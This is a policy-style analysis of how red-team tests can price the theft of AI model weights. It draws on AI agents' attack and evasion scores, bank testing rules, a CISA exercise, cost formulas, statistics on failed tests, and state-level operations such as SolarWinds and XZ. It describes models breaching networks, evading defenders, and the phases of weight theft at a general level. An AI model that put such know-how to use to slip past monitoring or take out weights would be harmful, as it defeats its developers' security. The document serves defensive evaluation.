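AI agents have so far improved less at avoiding detection. The AI security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. The cost of attacking a company with an alert security team may therefore have fallen less sharply than the cost of attacking an unmonitored range.

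Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". That seems to conflict with AISI's view that the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the model. A model can meet OpenAI's definition of that rating by carrying out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. Irregular and AISI probably mean different things by "hardened", so a requirement should list a network's defences instead of calling it hardened.

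Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. A real company gives an attacker more ways in, including employees to deceive, but also more to search. In July, David Slater, a co-founder of the AI red-teaming company Armadin, said the field was "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026).

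### Attacks on real systems

Some evidence comes from real systems, but it rarely includes a price. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that they mostly used basic methods, such as logging in with exposed credentials. AISI also spent two weeks using several models to look for errors in a test copy of its own research platform, and found a previously unknown one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

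At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into almost all of the United States' classified systems, "not in weeks but in hours". He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reports a weaker account from an unnamed official, who told the Associated Press that the model identified certain flaws within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Neither account gives the model's starting access or the cost, so neither can support an estimate of the work factor.

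Criminals' behaviour is better evidence that attacks have become cheaper. In November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the lower costs largely to freely available attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. None of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new. The savings have therefore gone first to people attacking badly defended organisations. The NCSC's report gives little information about what it would cost to break into a careful one.

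### When a cost figure expires

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July. A company with Zero Energy's defences could have tested them with that model and reported that every attack failed. Four months later, GPT-6.2 Astra would have broken through the same defences every time for the price of a hotel room. A safe's rating also becomes less reliable as tools improve, but this usually takes years.

A cost figure therefore needs a date and a named set of tools. The Zero Energy result might read: "November 2026; GPT-6.2 Astra, pre-release version, safeguards off; foothold without credentials; no active defenders; 12 successes in 12 runs; median $168 and 15.4 hours." The version matters because the two versions of Mythos Preview got different results on the same range. The record should also name the software that runs the agent. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s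 own AI threat ranking*, inexpensive software was enough to change Booz Allen's ranking of AI models.

The growth in time horizons gives a rough guide to how often a company should repeat the test. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of task models can handle grows by a factor of about 1.6 between quarterly tests and almost 6 between annual ones. A requirement could also call for a new test whenever a much stronger model or attack tool appears. Testing with the best closed model, with its safeguards off, gives the company some warning of what attackers may be able to do with open models several months later.

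Repeating the test is fairly cheap once the company has a safe copy of its network to attack. Twelve runs at about $168 each cost roughly $2,000 in tokens, less than one day of a red team's work at $300 an hour.

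## Assumed-breach tests and the cost of each phase of an attack

The $168 attack on Zero Energy started from a foothold, so that price covers only part of a theft. A thief who wants a company's model weights has to get in, move from the first computer to more useful ones, reach the machine that holds the weights, and take a copy out. These four phases require different skills, and the thief faces different defences in each.

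If a company hires a red team for six weeks and the team never gets in, the company learns only that one team couldn't enter by certain methods in that time. A bribed employee or an unknown software flaw could still let an intruder in, and the company hasn't tested whether that intruder could copy the weights unnoticed.

An assumed-breach test avoids this problem by starting the red team inside, for example with an ordinary employee's laptop and login. Alternatively, the team can start outside and receive help whenever it gets stuck.

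### The rules for testing banks

Financial regulators publish detailed rules for these tests. The Bank of England has used its CBEST scheme since 2014, and the European Central Bank (ECB) publishes a similar framework, TIBER-EU. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires significant institutions to run such tests at least every three years, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). The table draws on the Bank of England's *CBEST implementation guide*, the ECB's *TIBER-EU framework* (2025) and the detailed DORA rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025).

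| | CBEST | TIBER-EU and DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of testing | About 14 weeks, with no fixed minimum | At least 12 weeks of active attack |
| Scenarios | Based on current threat intelligence from an accredited outside firm | At least three, of which at most one may depart from known threats |
| Leg-ups | Agreed with the regulator and noted in the report | Planned in advance; the bank's control team provides them, and changes need the authority's test managers to agree |
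| Red team's report | Draft usually within two weeks | Within four weeks |
| Defenders' part | Interviews and a scored assessment of detection and response | Their own report and a joint replay of the attack, within ten weeks |

All these tests run on live systems, and only a small control team at the bank knows about them, so the defenders react much as they would to a real intruder. Before the attack, a threat intelligence firm studies who might target the bank and how, and the red team bases its plan on the resulting scenarios.

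TIBER-EU requires the plan to schedule each scenario in three parts, "in, through and out", with deadlines for possible leg-ups. If the red team misses a deadline, the control team can give it a leg-up so that it has time for the later parts. A leg-up can be information, such as a description of a payment system, or access, such as a login, but it should not hand over the target itself or switch off security controls. The ECB's guidance on test reports, *TIBER-EU* (2025), requires the red team to list every leg-up, every target it reached or missed, and every departure from the plan.

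These rules are meant to help banks improve, not to price attacks. The Bank of England says that CBEST "is not a pass/fail test", and it does not require the red team's report to include hours or money. The Bank does ask the testers what else they could have achieved with more time and resources. A regulator that wanted a costed estimate could ask for that answer in hours and dollars for each phase of the attack.

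The DORA rules imply a rough minimum effort. An external red team normally needs a manager with five years' experience and two testers with two years each. If all three work full time for 12 weeks, the test takes 1,440 hours of work, which costs $360,000 at $250 an hour.

### An attack on a critical infrastructure organisation

*Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes a real exercise in enough detail to separate the phases of the attack. An unnamed critical infrastructure organisation asked CISA to attack it, and the agency's red team did so over about three months, starting with no inside knowledge.

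To get in, the team first sent tailored emails to 13 employees. One of them ran the team's malicious files twice, but a security control that the team didn't know about stopped the files from working. The team then searched the organisation's internet-facing machines and found an unpatched service. Through it, the team discovered a web shell, a small program that lets a remote user run commands on a server. It was probably left over from an earlier security assessment. The organisation's defenders had already reported the flaw in the service, but nobody had fixed it.

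**Movement.** The web server's account could run some commands as an administrator without a password. The team used this access to read a shared file store holding the home folders of hundreds of users, and took 61 private keys and a file containing a working login. Within a week the team had moved to several Linux servers. About two weeks after entry, it controlled a domain controller, a machine that manages logins across the Windows network.

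**Reaching the target.** The team got into several sensitive business systems and administrators' workstations. It never found a way to the network containing the organisation's industrial equipment.

**Removal of data.** CISA's team aimed to reach sensitive systems without being caught and then provoke a response. It copied out user account information only to help its own attack, so the exercise doesn't measure how hard it would be to steal a large file.

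If the test had ended after the emails, the organisation would have appeared to keep the attackers out. But with two weeks of access through another route, the attackers compromised most of the Windows network.

The timings of the later phases are harder to use because CISA intervened twice. It told the organisation about the web shell straight after using it, which a real intruder would not do. The defenders then began hunting for the team and, over several weeks, cut its access to four machines. Later, CISA and its contacts at the organisation agreed that the defenders should stop blocking the team and only watch. The warning made the attack harder and the stand-down made it easier, and no one can say whether the two effects cancel out. Because the stand-down was in effect a leg-up, an estimate of the attack's cost would have to include the cost of evading or outlasting those defenders.

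### Advanced red-teaming in RAND's SL3 benchmark

RAND (2024) uses some of the same ideas in its security levels for AI developers. At SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, it calls for "advanced red-teaming" by an elite external team with substantial funding. The team gets the system's design and code as well as expanded access, tests insider threats, and pays particular attention to the weights and to how users prove their identity. It gets this much help because a defender at this level must assume attackers have "unexpected access or capabilities", perhaps because they work for the company or have zero-days.

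To test an insider threat, the team needs what an insider has, such as an employee's credentials. The team also needs expanded access because SL3 requires two independent security layers. If it has to get through them in order and the outer layer holds, nobody learns whether the inner one works. The team should attack each layer separately, with the company letting it past the other. A strict evaluator will count the failure of either layer as a failure of the system, since the company then has only one of the two required layers.

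RAND does not specify an amount for "substantial funding". One company could spend $200,000 on its test and another $5 million, and both could claim to meet the benchmark. Each would need to report its budget by phase alongside its result for readers to tell how much effort the weights had withstood.

Part of that budget should go to testing removal of the weights. Frontier models take up terabytes of storage, so the size of the file can slow a thief down if somebody notices the traffic. In another exercise, at a US federal agency, a fault in CISA's own software sent 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic in one afternoon, and the agency's tools did not flag it (CISA, 2024). At that rate, one terabyte would take 125 afternoons, but the traffic was accidental, so it doesn't show how fast a thief could go. To measure that, a test would have to send out dummy files of realistic size at increasing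 speeds and record when the defenders notice. At SL4, the next level up, RAND adds automated and manual attempts to remove the weights.

### Combining the phases

Suppose separate tests put the cost of one attempt at each phase at $50,000 for entry, $30,000 for movement, $120,000 for reaching the target and $40,000 for removal. An attacker who succeeds at every phase on the first attempt pays the total of $240,000. If each phase works half the time, that happens in one attack out of 16.

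Assume that any failure forces the attacker to start again from outside, for instance because the defenders discover the intrusion and close every account it used. If phase k costs c_k and succeeds with probability p_k, the expected cost of a successful attack with n phases is

E = Σ c_k / (p_k · p_(k+1) · … · p_n)

The product runs from phase k to the last phase. It appears because the attacker must repeat phase k every time that phase or any later one fails. In the example:

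| Phase | Cost of one attempt | Average number of attempts | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | $50,000 | 16 | $800,000 |
| Movement | $30,000 | 8 | $240,000 |
| Reaching the target | $120,000 | 4 | $480,000 |
| Removal | $40,000 | 2 | $80,000 |
| **Total** | **$240,000** | | **$1,600,000** |

Multiplying the whole $240,000 by 16 would give $3.84 million, which is too high because most attempts end before the attacker pays for the later phases.

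Under these assumptions, defences late in the attack are especially valuable. Halving the chance of successful entry to 25% raises the expected cost to $2.4 million, while halving the chance of successful data removal doubles it to $3.2 million, because each failure at the end wastes all the earlier work. But a red team that starts outside and gets one attempt has only a one-in-eight chance of getting far enough to try removing the data. With leg-ups, it can try every phase once for $240,000.

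The formula relies on three assumptions that do not hold in real attacks: that the phases are independent, that the attacker can retry without limit, and that neither side learns from a failure.

**Independence.** Suppose the company is either careless, so that each phase of an attack succeeds 90% of the time, or careful, so that each succeeds 10% of the time. If the analyst considers both equally likely, each phase still has a 50% chance of success. But the chance that a first attempt gets through every phase is 33%, rather than the 6% it would be if the phases were independent, because a company that is careless about keeping attackers out is probably careless inside its network too. The expected cost of an attack is about $310,000 against the careless company and $542 million against the careful one, so the $1.6 million estimate is wrong for both.

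The attacker's way in can also determine which later phases are possible. In its exercise at the federal agency, CISA's team took full control of one group of servers but had no credentials that would get it from there into the Windows network. It entered that network separately, by deceiving an employee with an email, and then took full control of it. Adding the cost of the first entry to the cost of the later movement would therefore price an attack that had not worked.

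The $1.6 million is an average that assumes attackers can retry until they succeed. An attacker needs a budget of about $1.2 million for an even chance of success and about $3.5 million for a 90% chance. If the company's response makes a second attempt impossible, the attacker spends $100,000 on average for a one-in-16 chance, and a larger budget doesn't improve those odds.

**No learning.** An attacker who fails to reach the target may keep the foothold and try again from there. Both sides may also do better the next time:

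| Change to the example | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| None | $1,600,000 |
| The attacker repeats only the phase that failed | $480,000 |
| Every attempt after the first costs half as much, because the attacker reuses tools and knowledge | $850,000 |
| After the first failed attempt, the company halves the chance of entry | $2,350,000 |

The cost estimate depends most on whether a failure sends the attacker back to the start, which in turn depends on how thoroughly the defenders remove an intruder they have found. CISA's team kept access to four machines through several weeks of attempts to expel it, partly because it had hidden itself differently on each one. For a company whose defenders do no better, $480,000 is a closer estimate than $1.6 million.

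Repeated runs with AI agents could measure the chances of success, but mainly in the phases that involve only computers.

### Pricing a leg-up

An assumed-breach test in the example would skip entry and measure the other three phases. Their expected cost is $800,000. To get the cost of the whole attack, an analyst might add the $50,000 that one attempt at entry costs. That is a large underestimate for two reasons. Half the attempts at entry fail, so each foothold really costs $100,000 on average. The attacker also needs eight footholds, because the last three phases succeed together only once in eight times. If F is the average cost of a foothold, the total is

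$800,000 + 8F

An outsider who can capture working logins at the red team's recorded price of $20,000 each would therefore expect to spend $960,000. An outsider who has to bribe a new employee for each attempt, at $150,000 a bribe, would expect to spend $2 million. A dishonest employee pays nothing for a foothold but will probably get only one attempt, with a one-in-eight chance of success.

When a team receives a leg-up in the middle of a test, the cost of the phase it skipped is harder to determine. If the team has spent $50,000 trying to get in without succeeding, it has to add an estimate of how much more it would have needed. The reliability of that estimate depends on why the team received the leg-up. The ECB allows leg-ups both when time runs short and when the bank has successfully protected itself. A team that was two days from finishing an exploit can estimate the remaining cost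 fairly well, but a team that had run out of ideas can only guess.

The help should also match what the attacker would have gained at that stage. A deceptive email usually captures an ordinary employee's login. If the company gives the team an administrator's account instead, the team skips much of the movement phase and will underestimate what that phase costs. The log should therefore record exactly what each leg-up allowed the team to do.

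### The case against starting inside

A security manager who has spent most of the budget on keeping intruders out may object that an assumed-breach test ignores that work and makes the company look weaker than it is. Almost any company does badly once an attacker has a login, and executives may take "the team reached the weights in four days" to mean that anyone on the internet could do the same.

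The ECB answers that red teams face limits that criminals and spies do not. Real attackers may have months to prepare, and they can ignore the law and ethics. A team that can't threaten an employee or spend a year looking for a flaw will sometimes fail to get in where a real attacker would succeed, and a leg-up partly compensates for this. The ECB therefore wants teams to be given information that an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time and fewer scruples. The Bank of England adds, in *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, that simulated insiders test controls within the network, "where defences may be less concentrated".

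This is a good reason to test the inside, but the cost of the inside phase is not the cost of the whole attack. The manager is right that a result such as "four days" should be reported with its starting point, which here is an ordinary employee's login, with the defenders unaware of the test. The manager's work on entry is then included in the estimate through F. In the example, every $10,000 that this work adds to the cost of a foothold adds $80,000 to the cost of stealing the weights, as long as the defenders inside can throw an intruder out.

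## Differences among red teams and what a failed attack shows

A red team that steals a company's model weights puts an upper bound on the cost of the theft. A failed attack is harder to interpret. Suppose a company pays a team $1 million to steal the weights, the team fails, and the company announces that the theft would cost more than $1 million. The announcement depends on four premises:

1. The team spent the whole $1 million on the attack.
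2. It worked as efficiently as the real attacker would.
3. It could use every method the real attacker could.
4. It did not succeed.

Red teams don't always spend the whole budget. Lardieri, Harrison and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Review of the Cyber Test Process*, analysed tests by the red team of the defence company Lockheed Martin. Most cyber tests continue until money or time runs out, but a few of these finished as much as two weeks early. One reason was that the system was so well hardened that no attacks were succeeding. A client would be especially keen to cite such a test, even though the team had stopped before using all its time.

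Efficiency is harder to check, because red teams and real attackers may spend their time on different things. In its own data, the security company Expel found movement from one machine to another only in red team exercises, not in real attacks. Expel's *When red teams go off the rails, who’s at fault?* suggests that some teams use methods designed for office computers against cloud systems, where an intruder may not need to move between machines. One vendor's data can't establish a general rule, but the money a red team spends on unnecessary steps is a poor guide to what an attacker would have to spend.

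A red team usually can't use all the methods available to a real attacker. A lawful team can't blackmail an employee, and it lacks some methods that only states have. *Red Team Methodology*, a Sandia web page, explains that a team may be able to imitate one adversary but not another, and that even a capable team may not use its full abilities in every test.

Whether a team succeeded also depends on how the contract defines success. A team that captures an administrator's password on the last afternoon of the test has failed if its goal was to copy the weights, but a real attacker would have continued the next day.

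### Testers who examined the same system

Red teams differ, so one team's failure is not a good guide to how the next would do. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten professionals $2,000 each to test a university network of about 8,000 machines, with up to ten hours of active work over four days. Individual testers made between 3 and 13 valid findings, and their total scores, which combined difficulty and severity, ranged from 25 to 111. The time they spent typing did not correlate with success.

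Together, the ten made 69 valid findings of 49 different flaws. Most of the testers found the same two flaws, but most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two testers. All ten found at least one critical flaw that gave them control of a system or administrator access, so on this network any of them would have counted as a success. On a better-defended network with only one of the rarer flaws, eight or nine of the ten would probably have missed it.

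All ten people missed some of the same flaws. Six found a flaw in a server's management page, but nobody found the same flaw on an older server, because modern browsers would not load its page. An AI agent that worked from the command line got into the older server. The agent missed a flaw that eight of the ten people found, because exploiting it required a graphical interface.

The test was shorter than most penetration tests, which take one to two weeks. The university's IT staff also knew about it and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The results therefore show how much testers differ at finding flaws, but not how much they differ at evading defenders.

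The flaws found can differ as much between methods as between people. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*, Finifter and Wagner studied nine versions of the same small web application. Finifter reviewed each version's source code by hand, and the two also attacked each version with an automated tool. The review found 71 flaws and the tool found 39, but only 19 were found by both. Eight of the 20 flaws Finifter missed resembled ones he had found elsewhere in the same program, so he already knew what to look for.

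The overlap between two independent searches can give a rough estimate of the total number of flaws, but here the overlap is too uneven to support one. The calculation gives 71 × 39 / 19, or about 146 flaws, which would mean that both searches missed about 55. However, 18 of the 19 shared flaws were in a single program, and without that program the same calculation gives 738.

Larger studies also found differences between methods and teams. In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022), Elder, Zahan and colleagues applied two manual and two automated methods to a medical records system with almost four million lines of code. Automated source code scanning found the most flaws, people exploring the system freely found more severe ones, and each method found some that the other three missed. In a university course described in *Structuring a Comprehensive Software Security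 Course Around the OWASP Application Security Verification* (2021), student teams working independently reported more than 450 flaws, of which 191 remained after duplicates and errors were removed.

More testers and more time don't reliably produce more findings. Lockheed Martin's data on teams of 3 to 20 people showed no statistically significant relationship between team size and number of findings. In one large defence programme, findings peaked at 153 in the first week and dropped in the next two, then surged in weeks four and eight. If testing had stopped after week three, the team would have seemed to be running out of flaws to find.

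Companies can also open a test to a crowd. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) examined 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne and found that each researcher has increasing difficulty finding further flaws, which is a reason to add new people instead of paying the same ones for longer. Lin's ten testers fit this pattern, since together they found almost four times as many flaws as the best individual. But nobody gave one tester all 100 hours, and comparisons between a crowd and a single team with the same budget are hard to find.

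These studies mainly count flaws, and in none of them did several independent red teams run full campaigns against the same well-defended company. Nobody seems to have measured the variation that matters most, which is how often one good team fails where another would succeed.

### How many failures a claim needs

Even if all four premises hold, the team may simply have been unlucky. If each of n independent, comparable teams has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

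p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Teams that all failed | 95% upper bound on the chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 9.8% |

For large n, the bound is about 3/n. One failure rules out very little, because even an attack that works 90% of the time sometimes fails.

By the same bound, a company would need five teams to spend $1 million each and fail before it could say with 95% confidence that an even chance of stealing the weights costs more than $1 million. A stricter requirement might be that no outsider with $1 million has more than a one-in-ten chance. Showing this at the same confidence level with failed attacks alone would take 29 teams and $29 million, and the result would still apply only to attackers comparable to those teams.

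A company can't reach 29 trials by counting one team's attempts separately. Kaur (2026) makes this point about tests of AI models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, and it applies equally to company networks. An expert who tries a hundred attacks, choosing each based on the last, has run one campaign, which counts as one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared knowledge. Repeated runs of one AI agent can meet this condition, but they measure only how often that agent succeeds.

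### Weak teams and shared blind spots

The upper bound ignores anything the company knew before the test. A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior probability and updates it after each result. Suppose a system is either weak, meaning that the real attacker has an affordable way in, or strong, meaning that there is none. Before the test, the company considers the two equally likely. No team can succeed against a strong system, and each team succeeds against a weak one with probability d. After n independent failures, the probability that the system is weak is

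(1 − d)ⁿ / ((1 − d)ⁿ + 1)

A good team might have d = 0.8 and a poor team d = 0.3. The table also includes results for good teams that are not independent.

| Teams | After 1 failure | After 3 failures | After 5 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, independent | 17% | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| Poor, independent | 41% | 26% | 14% |
| Good, with a shared blind spot | 17% | 9.2% | 9.1% |
| Good, but always succeed or fail together | 17% | 17% | 17% |

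In the row with the shared blind spot, one in ten weak systems can be breached only by a method that none of the teams would try. Each team still succeeds against 80% of weak systems overall. The first few failed attacks are informative, but hiring more such teams never brings the probability that the system is weak below about 9%.

Tools can share blind spots too. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested nine scanners on 194 passwords, keys and similar secrets exposed by web applications. All nine missed the same 27 (14%), which only a manual search found. A company could hire ten teams that rely on those scanners, get ten clean reports and still have an exposed key.

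Statisticians roughly correct for correlated results by treating m results, where any two have correlation ρ, as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten teams whose results have a pairwise correlation of 0.3 would count as about 2.7 independent teams. Kaur calls this a first-order approximation and warns against putting the reduced number into the exact formula for the upper bound.

The prior also matters. If earlier teams have broken into almost every similar company, a 90% prior probability of weakness is more reasonable than 50%. One good team's failure then lowers the probability only to 64%, and five failures by good teams that share the blind spot lower it to 47%.

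In practice, teams sometimes break into strong systems too, perhaps through a lucky guess. A failure then multiplies the odds that the system is weak by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀), where q₁ is the team's chance of success against a weak system and q₀ its chance against a strong one. In one of Kaur's examples, q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, so one failure divides the odds by nine. If q₀ is 0.85 instead, a failure divides them by only 1.5. To interpret a failure, the company therefore needs to know how much more often the team gets into weak systems than strong ones, not just that it usually gets in.

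A successful attack needs no such correction, but someone has to confirm that it happened. In Lin's study, one version of the AI agent was right in only 55% of its reports. It sometimes mistook a redirect to the login page for a successful login.

### Herley's argument

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that no observation can show that a system is secure, because that would mean showing that no attack will ever succeed. A successful attack can disprove the claim that a set of measures is sufficient for security, but no test can confirm it. Conversely, no observation can disprove the claim that a system is insecure, because even after years without a breach, one could still come.

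The same reasoning applies to claims that a measure is necessary. Refuting one would require finding a system that is secure without the measure, but nobody can observe that a system is secure. Herley used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for 15 years without incident, but this doesn't refute the advice that passwords must be longer. As a result, defenders keep adding measures and never get evidence that would let them drop one. The combined advice can become absurd, since keeping a different strong password for each of 100 accounts would mean memorising as much random information as the first 1,362 digits of pi.

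After a red team attack fails, a consultant can still insist that the company is insecure, even if the company disagrees, because no further test could prove that it is secure.

As a partial remedy, Herley suggests stating the conditions and time period a claim covers. The requirement that no outsider with $1 million has more than a one-in-ten chance of copying the weights within a year includes both. If the requirement holds, two independent teams with that budget will both succeed at most 1% of the time, so two successes would be strong evidence against it.

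Another reply is that security claims can't be confirmed, but that this isn't unusual. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) compares them to scientific theories and mathematical theorems. Karl Popper thought that theories improve when observations refute them, and Imre Lakatos thought that theorems improve through proofs and counterexamples. On this view, each successful attack shows how to correct the claim it refutes. This explains well how defences improve, but it doesn't help a buyer decide how much to trust a claim that nobody has refuted yet.

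The Bayesian calculation gives a more practical answer, because a buyer can act on a probability without proof. Herley's argument still applies to attacks that no team would try. In the example, those attacks account for the 9% that remained no matter how many attempts failed. The company had to assume that figure because its tests couldn't measure it.

Researchers disagree about which standard to apply. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot reviewed a decade of calls to make security research more scientific and found little clarity about what "scientific" means in this field.

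### Clients who would rather pass

The client usually chooses the team, scope and length of the test. This is sensible if the client mainly wants to find flaws, but the client has a reason to choose a weak test if a regulator, insurer or customer will treat a failed attack as a pass.

With the success rates from the Bayesian example, a company with a weak system has a 20% chance of passing if it hires a good team and a 70% chance if it hires a poor one. It can improve its chances by excluding deceptive emails from the scope or ending the test after three weeks. It can also commission several tests and publish only the best result. If each team has a 50% chance of getting in, at least one of four teams will fail 94% of the time.

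A manager may limit a red team test without being dishonest, for example by excluding a system because an outage would be expensive or by choosing the cheapest team because the budget is small. The red team also has mixed incentives, since it may want the client's next contract but can build its reputation by breaking in. It is unclear how much these incentives distort results, because clients rarely publish red team reports in full.

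Kaur proposes that organisations publish their goals, methods and decision criteria before a test, so that they can't reinterpret the result afterwards. She also recommends independent evaluators, since better statistics can't remove a conflict of interest. A regulator could choose the red team and require the company to register every test before it starts. Readers would then know whether a reported failure came from the only test or from one of four.

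### Planted flaws and payment for success

A company can measure a team's ability by planting flaws in a copy of its network. If the team finds eight of ten, that suggests a detection rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 97.5%. If the team then fails to break in through any real flaw, a prior probability of 50% that the system is weak falls to between about 2% and 36%. If the team had found only two of the ten planted flaws, its failure would be much weaker evidence that the system is secure.

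Reviewers can easily miss even simple planted flaws. *Less is More* (2022) describes an experiment in which participants reviewed code containing two such flaws. One flaw was found by 37% of the participants and the other by 53%.

The planted flaws have to be about as hard to find and exploit as the real ones, which is difficult to arrange because nobody knows what the remaining real flaws are like. Finding separate flaws also doesn't show that a team can combine them into a theft. To test that, the company would have to plant a complete route to a dummy file and see how many teams reach the file.

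Planted flaws can also motivate testers. Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024), in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, modelled a bounty programme in which researchers search only if the expected reward exceeds their costs. In one example, two researchers consider looking for a flaw that may not exist. If the whole prize budget is offered for that flaw, each searches with a probability of about 12%. Moving part of the budget to a planted flaw that every searcher will find raises the probability to 22%.

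In this model, one planted flaw is enough, and the easier it is to find, the better it works as an incentive. Measuring a detection rate, however, requires several flaws of realistic difficulty. A company that wants both an incentive and a detection rate should plant both kinds and leave the easy flaw out of the rate.

The company must also be able to prove which flaws it planted. Otherwise, it could dismiss an embarrassing discovery by claiming the flaw was part of the test. Gersbach and colleagues suggest a cryptographic commitment. Before the test, the company publishes a code that is computed from the planted flaws but reveals nothing about them. Afterwards, it discloses the flaws, and anyone can check that they match the code. A notary could serve the same purpose without the cryptography.

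Hiring several teams reduces the effect of luck, but they should differ in their methods as well as their staff. One could focus on software flaws, another could focus on deceiving employees, and a third could use AI agents. Sandia National Laboratories (2017) describes a kind of red teaming designed to test hypotheses, often with several teams and a measurement plan. The cost depends on how many adversaries the teams imitate and how many experiments and rounds of assessment they run.

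Each team should report the methods it could not use and how many planted flaws it found, along with its log of hours and spending by route. If a team spends $900,000 of a $1 million test on one software flaw, the test provides little evidence about bribery or stolen logins.

Paying a bonus for success gives a red team a reason to keep going. Suppose a team on a fixed fee has finished its planned work and has one more idea, which would cost $60,000 to try and has a 25% chance of success. Trying it makes financial sense for the team only if success brings a bonus of more than $240,000. The bonus also gives the client another reason to narrow the scope of the test, since the client pays more if the team gets in. A regulator could avoid this by collecting the bonus money from all the companies it supervises and paying the teams itself.

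## Estimating a state's capability from a red team with a limited budget

Hiring more and better red teams improves a company's estimate of what an attacker with a similar budget could do. Estimating what a foreign intelligence service could do is harder, because the red team may cost $1 million while a state that badly wants the company's model weights might spend $1 billion. At $250 an hour, $1 million pays two people for a year and $1 billion pays 2,000.

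Very few operations could cost that much. The US Defense Department allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, and North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million on them, according to figures collected by RAND. A thousandfold gap is therefore close to the worst case, but a hundredfold gap raises the same difficulty.

A cipher's designer can offset such a gap with a slightly longer key, but a company network has no equivalent.

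### Two curves through the same point

Here are invented chances of success against two companies.

| Attacker's budget | Company with a smooth curve | Company with a jump |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 5% | 5% |
| $1 million | 10% | 10% |
| $10 million | 18% | 12% |
| $100 million | 31% | 95% |
| $1 billion | 47% | 97% |

Each tenfold increase in budget doubles the odds of success against the first company. Extra money makes little difference against the second until the attacker can afford to place an agent among the engineers who run the servers, after which almost every attack works.

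A $1 million red team fails nine times out of ten against either company, so a failure is no help in distinguishing them. Repeating the test a hundred times would give a more precise estimate of an attacker's chance of success at $1 million, but the chance at $1 billion would remain as uncertain as before.

Separating the curves with $10 million exercises would take roughly 200 of them, at a total cost of $2 billion, because the success rates at that budget are 18% and 12%. A single $100 million exercise would be far more informative, since a failure would be about 14 times as likely at the first company as at the second, but hardly any company would pay for it.

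Jumps are plausible because many abilities are all or nothing. An attacker with only half the price of an exploit cannot buy it, and an agent who fails the job interview provides no access.

### What a hired team can't buy or lawfully use

RAND lists 38 ways to attack model weights. It judges eight of them probably infeasible for the three weakest of its five attacker classes but feasible for OC4 or OC5, the two strongest. Paying a commercial red team more would not give it most of what these strongest attackers have.

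A state can hold many zero-days and pick the one that fits the target, while a team with $1 million might afford one good exploit, if a broker agreed to sell it.

The law rules out other methods. A client can let a red team attack its own systems but can't give permission to attack its suppliers. Even the US military has this problem. DOT&E's *FY 2024 Annual Report* (2025), from the Pentagon's operational testing office, criticises the department for continuing to move critical data to commercial clouds without running its own realistic tests of their security. A lawful team also can't tap a cable between two data centres or serve a cloud provider with a secret order to hand over data. RAND mostly assumes a foreign state that works covertly, and warns that a company will find it much harder to defend itself if its own government has a history of such operations at home.

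The red team also has less time. Its client usually wants results within months, while an intelligence service can place someone in a junior job and wait several years for them to be promoted.

### SolarWinds, XZ and Stuxnet

Three well-documented operations show how these advantages work in practice.

SolarWinds makes software for managing computer networks. Intruders had entered its systems by September 2019. They tested whether they could alter its code, and from March 2020 they sent customers an update containing a backdoor. About 18,000 customers received it. The intruders, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, then broke into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The operation became public only in December 2020. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said his company thought more than 1,000 engineers had probably worked on it, an outsider's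 estimate based on what Microsoft saw. A customer's red team could not have copied this attack, because the customer had no right to let anyone break into SolarWinds.

XZ Utils is a free compression program, and on some Linux systems the remote-login service loads part of its code. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing improvements and gradually won the trust of the program's maintainer. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it about a month later after noticing that logins took half a second longer than they should. Many researchers suspect a state was responsible, but they infer this mainly from the patience and skill involved.

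This operation may have been cheap. If one person worked on it half-time for 28 months, that is about 2,300 hours of labour, or $580,000 at $250 an hour. A $1 million budget would have covered that. A commercial team would still not have tried it, because it took more than two years and endangered thousands of strangers' computers.

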